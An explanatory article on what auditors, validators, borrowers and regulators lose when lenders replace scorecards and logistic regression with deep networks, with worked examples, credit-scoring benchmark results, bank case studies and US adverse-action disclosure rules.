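# What auditors and regulators lose when deep networks replace classical statistical models

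## What can an auditor read in a classical model but not in a deep network?

Lenders, insurers, courts and intelligence agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, what a driver pays for insurance, which defendants are released before trial and whose phone records to examine. For decades, most of these models were simple enough that an outsider with the paperwork could follow a single case from the inputs to the result. A credit model was a table of points, courts added up scores on checklists, and intelligence analysts drew charts of who had phoned or paid whom. Deep networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, can now do much of the same work, and some large institutions have begun using them. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 330 million weights that is used in credit decisions for more than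 100 million customers of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank.

The switch from classical models to deep networks matters most to people who did not build the model. Auditability is how well those people can check what a model does, why it does it and whether anyone should use it. Its four parts come up in all of these fields.

Documentation is the written record of the model, and an auditor asks whether a competent stranger could recompute one person's score from it alone. Contestability is the ability of the person affected to learn the basis of a decision and challenge it. Here the auditor asks which fact would change the result if the person proved it wrong. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argued that an explanation helps with this only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and if showing one false would change the decision. Validation is the testing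 of a model, before and during its use, by someone independent of its developers. Validators check early on whether the predicted risk rises when the applicant's record gets worse. Regulatory acceptance depends on what evidence an institution must produce before its regulator will let it use the model.

### The models

Most of the classical models are weighted sums. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight (its coefficient), adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. A scorecard is a logistic regression written as a table of points, with one row for each band of each input. Insurers set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), the wider family that includes logistic regression. The classical tools in intelligence work are the link graph, an analyst's chart of contacts, and graph factorisation, which approximates a table of who is linked to whom by multiplying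 short lists of numbers, one for each person or thing.

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts all the weights together. A transformer is a deep network suited to sequences, such as the words of a text or the payments on an account. A tabular foundation model is a deep network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without retraining.

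Random forests and gradient boosting are neither classical in this sense nor deep. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors that the earlier trees left.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, gives three examples of models that auditors commonly encounter: a logistic regression, a network with layers of 256 and 128 units, and a boosted model of 300 trees, each six levels deep. For a table with twenty inputs, an auditor would have 21 numbers to inspect in the logistic regression, about 38,000 in the network, and up to 19,200 leaves in the boosted model.

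According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression had become lenders' default by the 1990s, partly because people could read its coefficients directly and regulators accepted the scorecards, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending since. Nubank looks like an exception, but its network replaced a boosted-tree model, not a scorecard.

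### A scorecard with three inputs

Suppose a lender's model has three inputs: m, the number of missed payments; u, the share of available credit in use, from 0 to 1; and y, the years the applicant has lived at the same address. It computes

z = −3.0 + 1.2m + 2.0u − 0.1y

where z is the log-odds of default, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. The probability itself is 1/(1 + e^−z). An applicant with one missed payment, 80% of credit in use and four years at the address has z = −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.6, which is a risk of 35.4%.

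An auditor can interpret that line without any data or software. The signs show that missed payments and heavy credit use raise the risk and that a settled address lowers it. One missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^1.2, or about 3.3, for every applicant. That is the same effect as 60 percentage points of credit use, and it would take twelve years at an address to offset it. The auditor can also calculate by hand the effect of changing one input. If the applicant pays the balance down to 30% of the limit, z falls by exactly 1.0 and the risk drops to 16.8%. A working scorecard would cut each input into bands and rescale the weights, so that if 20 points stood for a doubling of the odds, a missed payment would take about 35 points off the score.

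With the same line, an auditor can largely answer all four questions. An outsider can recompute the score. An applicant whose missed payment was the bank's own mistake can work out how much the correction would change the score, and a lender that must give a refused applicant reasons can take them from the terms of the sum. The validator can compare the three coefficient signs with what loan officers already know, and the regulator can see the entire model.

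Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent. Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has a meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it reaches a single solution. The small scorecard is transparent in all three senses. Researchers still sort models this way, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

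### One hidden unit

Now add a single unit of the kind that deep networks contain:

z = −3.0 + 1.2m + 2.0u − 0.1y − 2.5 × max(0, m + u − 1.5)

The function max(0, ·), called the rectified linear unit or ReLU, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For the applicant above, m + u is 1.8, so the unit outputs 0.3 and the new term lowers the score by 0.75. The log-odds fall to −1.35 and the risk to 20.6%. The table compares the two models for this applicant and some similar ones.

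| Applicant, four years at the address | Scorecard | With the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment, 80% of credit used | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| One missed payment, 50% used | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| One missed payment, 30% used | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| No missed payments, 80% used | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Two missed payments, 80% used | 64.6% | 6.6% |

In the second model, an applicant's predicted risk rises as they pay down debt from 80% to 50% of the limit, then falls as they continue to 30%. A second missed payment cuts the predicted risk by two thirds. Any validator would object to this behavior, but they would have to find it first, because it can't be seen from the +1.2 and +2.0 that are still in the formula.

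The effect of credit use in this model depends on the applicant, so there is no single coefficient for an auditor to read. The slope on credit use (u) is +2.0 for applicants with no missed payments and −0.5 for those with two or more. For applicants with exactly one missed payment, it is +2.0 until half the credit is in use and −0.5 from there on.

Training can produce a term like this from genuine data. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Borrowers in visible trouble might likewise default less often if the lender's staff had helped them. The pattern would be real, but a lender who relied on it to approve new loans would lose money.

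The unit is hard to read mainly because it mixes two inputs, rather than because it bends. An auditor could easily draw a bend in credit use alone as a curve and inspect it. Generalised additive models work this way, adding up one curve per input, and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes their readability to the absence of interactions between inputs. Tree ensembles and networks with several layers include these interactions, which is one reason they can be more accurate.

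### From one unit to millions

An auditor can still fully read a network with one unit, as two scorecards and a rule for choosing between them. Where m + u is at most 1.5, the original formula applies. Above that, the formula becomes z = 0.75 − 1.3m − 0.5u − 0.1y. Any network of ReLU units can be broken down in the same way, since each unit is either on or off for a given applicant, and for each pattern of on and off units the network reduces to one weighted sum. Some specialists in bank validation therefore do not consider such networks opaque. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) classes them as locally interpretable, with an exact linear formula for every applicant and no need for a separate explanation method.

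This is correct, but the number of formulas grows quickly. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that a single layer of n units can divide its inputs into nearly 2^n regions, each with its own formula. Trained networks have far fewer. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), a straight line through the input space of a 96-unit network crossed about as many regions as there were units. But *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports roughly 40,000 regions in one two-dimensional slice of a 192-unit network's input space.

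Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) tried the decomposition on credit data in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. The team, partly from the bank Wells Fargo, trained a network of 160 units on four fifths of a set of 9,871 records released by the scoring company FICO. The decomposition produced 7,423 linear models, each covering one region of the inputs. That was nearly one model for each applicant in the training data. In 98.2% of the regions, there was only one applicant or all the applicants had the same outcome, and the team considered models based on so little data unreliable. A smaller network of ten units, trained on home loans, had 62 regions. Its decomposition helped the team confirm that a higher credit score went with a lower risk of default, as a validator would expect.

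They also merged neighbouring regions with similar weights and refitted a formula to each group. This reduced the home-loan network to three formulas and the FICO network to one, a plain logistic regression that predicted no worse than the original. That is a useful finding about the data, but the merged version is a different model, and an auditor who reads it learns about the model in use only if the bank switches to the merged version.

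The exact formula for one applicant has another weakness. In the toy example, it gives this applicant's slope on credit use as −0.5 but doesn't show that the slope reverses once credit use drops below half.

The decomposition also does not extend to the networks that banks have been building lately. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of transformers with up to a billion weights, which the digital bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events from 26 million user records. Their units use a smooth curve in place of the ReLU's sharp corner, and their attention layers, which let each event affect how the network processes the others, multiply inputs together. A finite list of linear formulas therefore cannot reproduce these models exactly.

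An auditor might try to name the units instead. The one in the toy network would be easy to label, perhaps as "overstretched". This mostly fails in larger networks because a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for exceptions in TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. They gave it hospital emergency department records and compared its units with diagnosis codes. Most units matched no particular code. The best match scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 would mean that a unit responded to only one code, and the strongest matches were statistically significant in only two of the four prediction tasks.

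Deep networks have some readable internal structure. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) shows that researchers can recover the coefficients of simple linear relationships from TabPFN's internal states. But the researchers knew which coefficients they were looking for, and an auditor usually does not. Barez and colleagues survey the field of methods for interpreting networks' internals and judge that these methods are often incomplete, scale poorly and have been developed mainly on language models.

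### Complexity, secrecy and inputs without names

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that people call a model a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Its main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. A court order or a clause in a purchasing contract can end secrecy, but disclosure helps little when a model is too complicated. An auditor would learn hardly anything if Nubank published all 330 million of its model's weights.

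Unnamed inputs are a separate barrier to auditing, even when the formula is simple. For quick tests of PRAGMA, Ostroukhov and colleagues freeze the network, take the list of numbers it uses to summarise a customer, and fit an ordinary logistic regression to that list. The list holds 192 numbers in the smallest version and 1,024 in the largest. Each number gets a coefficient with a sign and a size, as in a scorecard. But a refused borrower cannot dispute a weight of, say, 0.4 on the 117th number, and a validator cannot compare it with experience, because the number has no name. Graph factorisation has the same defect, although it uses no deep network, because the numbers in its lists are also unlabelled.

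Boosted trees and random forests are opaque only because they are complex. A person can follow one small tree but not the sum of 300. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) records the convention that single decision trees and linear regression are transparent, while random forests and deep learning are opaque. Rudin also groups boosted trees and forests with deep networks as complex models. However, the inputs to these tree-based models still have names. Nubank's earlier boosted model had 291 inputs, such as average spending over a given period, and a validator could at least ask what each was for and vary it to see what happened.

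An auditor can read about as much in a deep network that works on that same table of named inputs as in boosted trees. The auditor loses more when the network builds its own inputs from raw records. At Nubank, the network replaced much of what the hand-made transaction features did, and Braithwaite and colleagues report that they could delete 90% of the features it had made redundant without losing performance. The network still uses some named inputs, including credit bureau scores. Visa and the fraud-detection company Featurespace have also pretrained models on raw sequences of consumer transactions, according to the overview in *CADENCE* (2026).

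### Where coefficients mislead

The three-input scorecard makes classical models look easier to read than many of them are. Lipton's paper largely argued against the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable. A person can't work through a weighted sum with hundreds of terms. Rudin, who favours simple models, cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Heavily engineered inputs also make a model hard to interpret, because the weight on something like the logarithm of a ratio of two moving averages has no everyday meaning. Lipton noted that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as deep networks, which can start from raw facts that anyone understands, such as a single card payment. Linear models clearly keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency.

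Correlated inputs cause more trouble in practice. Turner and McBurnett (2019), of the credit bureau Equifax, explain in *Predictive Models with Explanatory Concepts* that credit bureaus derive thousands of attributes from relatively few raw facts, so the attributes overlap by construction. For example, a borrower who has been 60 days late must first have been 30 days late. To show the effect on a regression, they simulated 5,000 cases with two closely correlated inputs of equal true weight, fitted a logistic regression, and repeated the exercise five times. The first input's coefficient ranged from −0.45 to 0.64, but the sum of the two standardised coefficients barely changed. An auditor who relied on the first coefficient in the run where it was negative would have concluded that the input lowered the odds of the outcome, when it actually raised them.

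Besides chance, the choice of other variables in the model can change a coefficient's sign. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also more likely to get vaccinated.

These failures limit what an auditor can learn about the world from a coefficient, but the coefficient still describes the model exactly. If a weight in a scorecard has the wrong sign, the scorecard raises applicants' scores where it should lower them, or the reverse, and anyone who reads it can catch the error and demand a correction. A deep network trained on the same overlapping inputs can contain the same mistake, but it has no single weight where an auditor could find it.

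Credit modellers deal with the problem by limiting how far inputs may overlap and dropping any variable whose coefficient has the wrong sign, even when the model predicts well with it. Turner and McBurnett say that this often sacrifices substantial gains in performance. They may overstate the loss, since they were promoting a patent-pending alternative, but the practice they describe means that some of a scorecard's clarity comes from leaving out information about risk.

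## How much more accurate are deep networks at scoring borrowers?

A deep network might score borrowers better than a scorecard by finding patterns that a weighted sum misses in the same table of named inputs. It might also do better by using records that a scorecard cannot take in, such as the raw list of payments on an account. An auditor usually loses less in the first case, because the inputs keep their names. Boosted trees can also find complicated patterns in a table, so a deep network that uses a table has to be compared with them as well as with the scorecard.

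Credit researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants, so halving everyone's predicted risk would not change it.

### Credit tables before pretraining

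For most of the past decade, lenders had no reason to switch to deep networks. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) updated a well-known 2003 comparison with newer methods. *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues) reports that the update covered 41 classifiers, found that several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, and recommended random forests as the benchmark for new methods. The update is weak evidence about deep networks, however, because credit researchers had largely ignored them until then.

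In 2021, Gunnarsson and colleagues ranked ten models, including deep networks, on four measures of performance. They used ten sets of retail loans, of 690 to 150,000 cases each. XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, had the best average rank, at 2.5, followed by a network with one hidden layer, at 3.1. Adding layers made the networks worse. Networks with three layers averaged 3.9, the same as logistic regression, and those with five averaged 5.1, even though the researchers tried 2,016 settings for the five-layer network and only one for logistic regression.

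Even the boosted trees were not much more accurate than the classical model. The team estimated a probability of about 58% that XGBoost's AUC was more than 0.01 higher than logistic regression's, and about 40% that the two were within 0.01 of each other. The larger gaps appeared on particular datasets, such as one of home equity loans, where the team suspected that the inputs had nonlinear effects or interactions that a weighted sum could not capture.

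The networks in this test were small, with at most 20 units in a layer, and each was trained on only one lender's table. Deep networks do well on images and text partly because they build useful features out of pixels and letters. In a credit table, people have already built many of the useful features, and a few thousand loans give a network little to learn from. Gunnarsson and colleagues concluded that deep learning did not seem appropriate for credit scoring.

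### How a tabular foundation model predicts

Pretraining changed this. A language model can apply what it learns from one text to another, but two lenders' tables may have no columns in common. Developers of tabular foundation models therefore pretrain the network on the general task of making predictions from a table. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in TabPFN and similar models in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*.

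The developers train the network on artificial tables generated by a program. For each table, the program draws a random mechanism that determines how the inputs arise and how the outcome depends on them, then uses it to generate rows. The network receives some rows with their outcomes and others without, and predicts the missing outcomes. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. After millions of tables, the developers freeze the weights.

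To score applicants, a lender gives the network its past loans, with their outcomes, and the new applications. The network returns a default probability for each applicant in a single pass, without changing its weights. The lender uses its loan file as an input instead of fitting a model to it in the usual sense, which changes what a validator has to test.

The training pushes the network towards a particular answer from probability theory. Write φ for a mechanism, D for the lender's past loans, x for the applicant's inputs and y for the outcome. The ideal prediction is

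p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

which is an average of the predictions that every possible mechanism would make, with more weight on the mechanisms that fit the lender's data. The network only approximates this average, and never computes the integral.

Suppose the generating program used only two mechanisms and drew them equally often. Under the first, half of all borrowers with a missed payment default, and under the second, one in ten do. The lender has records of four borrowers with a missed payment, two of whom defaulted. The chance of any particular pattern of two defaults in four is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under the first mechanism and 0.1² × 0.9² = 0.0081 under the second. The first mechanism therefore gets 88.5% of the weight in the average, and the predicted risk for a new applicant with a missed payment is 0.885 × 50% + 0.115 × 10%, or about 45%. With 40 past borrowers and 20 defaults,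 the second mechanism would have almost no weight and the prediction would be 50%.

So the developers' choice of mechanisms matters most when the lender has few loans. It can help if real borrowers behave like some of the generated ones and do harm otherwise. Baesens and colleagues point out that real defaults and recoveries may differ substantially from the artificial data.

The original TabPFN, from 2023, could handle only about a thousand rows. It compared each row with every other row, so the computation it needed grew with the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3, the latest version in the benchmark, first compresses each row into a short list of numbers and then compares the lists. It can handle a million rows of up to 200 inputs.

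### The same table, with and without pretraining

Baesens and colleagues compared 33 classifiers on 14 loan datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 cases, with default rates from 6.7% to 40%. They split each dataset into five parts and tested every model on each part after training it on the other four. They tuned the boosted trees and ordinary deep networks for each dataset but ran the foundation models as supplied.

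TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, at 0.764. The best boosted-tree method, CatBoost, averaged 0.750, and logistic regression averaged 0.715. The table also gives results for TabICLv2, another foundation model, and for two experiments with smaller samples and rarer defaults. Those experiments used fewer datasets and no tuning, so scores are not comparable across columns.

| Model | AUC, all 14 datasets | AUC, 750 loans | AUC, 15% defaults | AUC, 0.25% defaults | Average error in predicted default rate |
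|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 | 1.42 points too low |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.715 | 0.68 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 | 1.27 points too high |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.08 points too low |

The lead over boosted trees is consistent but small. TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but the median difference was just under 0.01. Baesens and colleagues treated differences of less than 0.01 as too small to matter in practice. On that basis, they estimated a 57% probability that TabPFN-3 was better than CatBoost and a 43% probability that the two were practically equivalent. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset, with an 87% probability of a meaningful advantage.

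Switching from logistic regression to CatBoost gives about 70% of the improvement that switching to TabPFN-3 does. A lender willing to give up its scorecard can therefore get most of the extra accuracy from boosted trees, and only the remaining 30% or so is a reason to use a deep network.

Pretraining seems to account for that remainder. The best deep network that learned from each dataset alone, a transformer called T2G-Former, had an AUC of 0.749, about the same as CatBoost. That is a better result than the deep networks had in 2021. But pretraining doesn't guarantee a good result. The original TabPFN scored 0.703, which is below logistic regression, and TabICLv2 came 29th out of 33 on one dataset despite its high average.

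Two features of the benchmark probably affect the size of these gaps. Its logistic regression used standardised numerical inputs, whereas a working scorecard divides each input into bands and can capture nonlinear effects. A carefully built scorecard might therefore do better than 0.715. The benchmark also split the loans at random, so the models were tested on loans from the same period as those they learned from. Lenders have to predict how future borrowers will behave, possibly in a different economy, and the benchmark does not show which model would be most accurate then.

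The foundation models' advantage was largest where data was scarce, as the two-mechanism example would suggest. On nine of the larger datasets, TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.023 when each was cut to 750 loans and by 0.009 at 30,000 loans. This could make the models attractive for new products or specialised loans, though a random sample of 750 loans from a large portfolio may be more varied than the first 750 loans of a new one.

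Rare defaults cause a similar shortage, because if almost everyone repays, a model learns little about defaulters even from thousands of loans. The team removed defaulters from six datasets to lower the default rate from 15% to 0.25%, or one loan in 400. TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost grew from about 0.012 to 0.035, and CatBoost ended up slightly behind logistic regression.

Logistic regression's AUC fell the least in this experiment, by 0.027, compared with 0.065 for TabPFN-3 and 0.087 for CatBoost. TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression therefore shrank by more than half. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, which can find fewer patterns, so it lost less when there were so few defaulters to learn from.

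Banks also need to predict how much of a loan they will lose if the borrower defaults, and here pretraining made a bigger difference. On seven datasets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. These predictions affect a bank's reserves more than they affect who gets a loan.

### Good rankings and wrong default rates

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but predicted too few defaults. Its average predicted risk was below the observed default rate in all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. The observed rate averaged 22.1%, so the model predicted about one-sixteenth fewer defaults than occurred. TabICLv2's average prediction was too low in 13 of the 14 datasets. CatBoost tended to predict too many defaults, and logistic regression was nearly unbiased, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points.

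When a logistic regression with a constant term is fitted in the standard way, its average predicted risk in the training data equals the observed default rate. If new borrowers resemble the old ones, the average will be about right for them too. A pretrained network has no such guarantee, because its weights are not fitted to the lender's loans.

A lender that only wants to approve the safest 80% of applicants can ignore the error, because it doesn't change the ranking. The error matters when a lender uses the probabilities themselves to set interest rates, loss provisions or capital. A bank that used TabPFN-3's probabilities without correcting them would set aside too little for losses.

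The usual remedy is recalibration. Platt scaling, for example, fits a logistic regression whose only input is the original model's score, which corrects the probabilities without changing how borrowers are ranked. Many banks already have a separate calibration step, so the flaw need not rule the model out. But Baesens and colleagues leave open whether such corrections stay reliable when defaults are few or the economy changes. They also report that TabPFN-3 had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (0.125, against 0.144 for logistic regression). Its predictions for individual borrowers were closer to the outcomes overall, even though their average was too low.

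### From AUC to defaults

A difference of 0.014 in AUC is hard for a borrower or a bank manager to interpret, but a few assumptions let us convert it into a number of loans. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10,000 of them would default, and the lender approves the 80,000 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, with the defaulters' curve centered on a higher score.

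The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is then √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.750 puts the averages 0.954 standard deviations apart, and 0.764 puts them 1.017 apart. The next step is to find the cut-off score that approves 80,000 people and count the defaulters below it.

| Model | AUC | Defaults among 80,000 approved | Default rate |
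|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval | 0.500 | 8,000 | 10.0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | about 5,560 | 7.0% |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | about 5,050 | 6.3% |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | about 4,830 | 6.0% |

Replacing logistic regression with CatBoost would prevent about 510 defaults. Replacing CatBoost with TabPFN-3 would prevent a little over 200 more, or about 4% of those that remained. If each default cost the lender $5,000, this second switch would save just over $1 million. Because the number of approvals is fixed, each default avoided also lets the lender approve one more borrower who would repay.

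These figures are illustrations, and real scores rarely follow such a simple pattern. The results also depend on what share of applicants the lender approves. If it approved only half, the same improvement in AUC would reduce defaults from about 1,930 to about 1,770, a smaller drop in number but a larger one in percentage terms. The calculation also assumes that the AUC holds for all applicants, although lenders normally observe repayment only among those they approved.

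A 4% cut in defaults is clearly worth having for a large lender, but the change is slight for an individual applicant. Among the 90,000 people who would have repaid, about 200 more would get a loan, or roughly one in 420.

### What raw transactions add

Braithwaite and colleagues' network at Nubank, nuFormer, takes as input each customer's sequence of transactions, which neither a scorecard nor boosted trees can use directly. A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, so the first step is to translate each transaction into a few tokens.

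For example, the network receives a card payment of 42.50 at a pharmacy on Tuesday 3 March as a series of tokens. One token shows that money left the account, another gives the amount as one of 21 bands, and three more give the month, day of the month and weekday. The rest are a handful of word fragments from the description on the statement. In one of the team's tests, a transaction took about 13 tokens on average, whereas plain text would need about 55. Roughly 160 transactions could therefore fit within the network's limit of 2,048 tokens, instead of 37. The longer history is useful because signs of financial trouble may build up over months.

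The team pretrained the network to predict the next token in customers' transaction histories, much as developers train a language model on text. The network's internal numbers at the last token of a history serve as a summary of that customer. A second network processes the bank's existing table of 291 named inputs. The final layers combine the two summaries into a probability that the customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months later. In this last stage, the team trained both networks together so that the first could learn what the table left out.

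Braithwaite and colleagues trained the combined model on 203 million records and tested it on 2 million from a later period. Its AUC was 1.25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the bank's boosted trees, which used the table alone. The team did not publish the AUC itself. If the boosted trees had an AUC of 0.750, the new model would have 0.759, and by the calculation above it would prevent about 140 defaults among 80,000 approvals. The bank now uses the new model for all its customers in one market.

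The team describes this gain as three times the improvement a successful upgrade usually brings. The advantage also held over a further six months of data, so it is better tested over time than any result in the 14-dataset benchmark.

Almost all of the gain came from giving the deep network access to the raw transactions. When the team gave it only the 291 named inputs, its AUC was just 0.08% higher than that of the boosted trees. Some of those inputs already summarised the same transactions, but the summaries left out the order of payments and most of the wording of their descriptions, and some of this missing information evidently helps to predict default.

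The named inputs were still more informative than the transactions. In a smaller test on 10 million records, a model with only the transactions had an AUC 2.83% below the combined model, while one with only the table of named inputs was 0.96% below. The network could replace many of the hand-made transaction inputs, but not the rest of the table, such as bureau scores, which contain information from other lenders that does not appear in a customer's own transactions.

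The gain also grew with the size of the network. With 20 million training records, a version with 24 million weights beat the boosted trees by 0.37%, and one with 330 million weights beat them by 0.62%. Scoring all the customers takes about five hours a day on 60 high-end graphics processors. A small lender could not easily copy this, and might do better with a tabular foundation model that someone else has already trained.

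### Larger claims from Revolut

The gains that Revolut reports for PRAGMA are about ten times as large. Ostroukhov and colleagues found that the largest version predicted default within 12 months with an AUC 12.4% higher than that of the bank's existing model. A second measure, which focuses on how well a model identifies the rare defaulters without flagging many other people, rose by 130.2%.

The two banks' figures cannot be compared directly. Revolut gives only relative changes, because it considers the absolute figures commercially sensitive, and it does not describe its existing model. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the existing model's AUC must have been below 0.89, but how far below is unknown. If that model was weak, a large gain would have been easy. PRAGMA also uses more data than nuFormer, including what customers do in the app, their trading and their communications with the bank.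 Revolut's results come from past data, whereas Nubank's model is in use.

In other Revolut tests, the middle-sized version beat the old model by 10.1%, but it beat an identical network without pretraining by only 1.6%. So most of its lead over the old model must have come from the extra data, the design of the network or the weakness of the old model.

The smallest version beat the old model by 6.2%. Its AUC was 4.9% higher with a short customer profile than without one, so the event history alone would put it only about 1% ahead of the old model. A scorecard could also use the facts in the profile, such as the customer's plan, region, balance band and account age, so the headline figure probably overstates what a lender gains from data that only a deep network can handle.

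Nearly all of the accuracy came from the numbers that the network had built, and the final formula added very little. With the smallest version of the network, an ordinary logistic regression on its 192 unnamed numbers came within about 0.2% of the AUC that the team got by adapting the network itself to credit scoring.

### Transactions with named results

A lender can use raw transactions without feeding unnamed numbers into its credit model. *CADENCE* describes a system at Slope, which assesses small businesses for credit. A business may have hundreds of payment streams, and Slope wants to know which will continue. Its earlier method searched for regular cycles in the dates of past payments. That method needed long histories and handled ordinary calendar habits poorly, such as paying on the last working day of the month.

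The replacement is a transformer with 2.7 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of nuFormer. For each stream, it predicts the size of the next payment and the probability that the payment will arrive on each of the next 200 days or not at all. Slope uses these predictions to calculate inputs such as how regular a stream is and how likely it is to continue, then gives them to a boosted-tree model that estimates the risk of default.

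With the other inputs unchanged, the new inputs reduced the loss rate by 13.1% at the same approval rate. Alternatively, the lender could approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate. As at Revolut, the comparison is with the company's own earlier system, so a better conventional method might have closed part of the gap.

The network that makes the forecasts and the boosted trees that use them are still hard to interpret. But a validator can check a forecast that a customer will pay within a month by waiting to see whether the payment arrives, and a business owner could dispute the forecast by producing the contract.

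## Can a refused borrower still be told why?

For decades, American lenders have had to tell borrowers why they were refused. The usual method of finding the reasons relies on a scorecard adding up separate points for each input, which a deep network does not do. How much a borrower loses when a lender switches to a deep network depends partly on what the law requires the lender to disclose, which is less than most people would expect.

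### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. According to the Federal Reserve Board's summary of section 701(d), the Act also generally requires a lender to notify any applicant against whom it takes "adverse action", which usually means refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must either give its reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b), the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

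The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

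But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a lender relies on outside information. A lender that uses a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors do not replace the reasons for the lender's own decision, which may differ. The lender must also name the company that supplied any consumer report that contributed to the refusal.

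PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender got the record. Similarly, a bank that scores customers on payment data from their accounts with it is using its own files, so the disclosures about outside sources do not cover that part of the decision.

Neither law requires a lender to disclose its formula. The formula alone would not be enough, since the applicant would still have to work out which factors mattered most.

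### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. In the 2022 circular, it took the position that a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. In the 2023 circular, it warned lenders not to pick reasons from the regulation's sample forms when the real reasons were different.

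The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn, by the National Consumer Law Center's count (NCLC, 2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency gave general grounds, such as reducing the burden on companies, and did not identify any error in either circular. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the guidance in the meantime.

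Lenders must still tell refused borrowers why, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), it did not change the section on adverse action notices. The main change was to discrimination claims. The regulation had allowed claims against neutral practices that harmed a protected group without a good business reason, but the CFPB now maintains that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. A lender can still break the rule by using a neutral input that someone meant as a stand-in for a trait such as race or sex. A deep network might construct such a stand-in from raw payment data without anyone intending it, and on the CFPB's reading the Act would not cover that.

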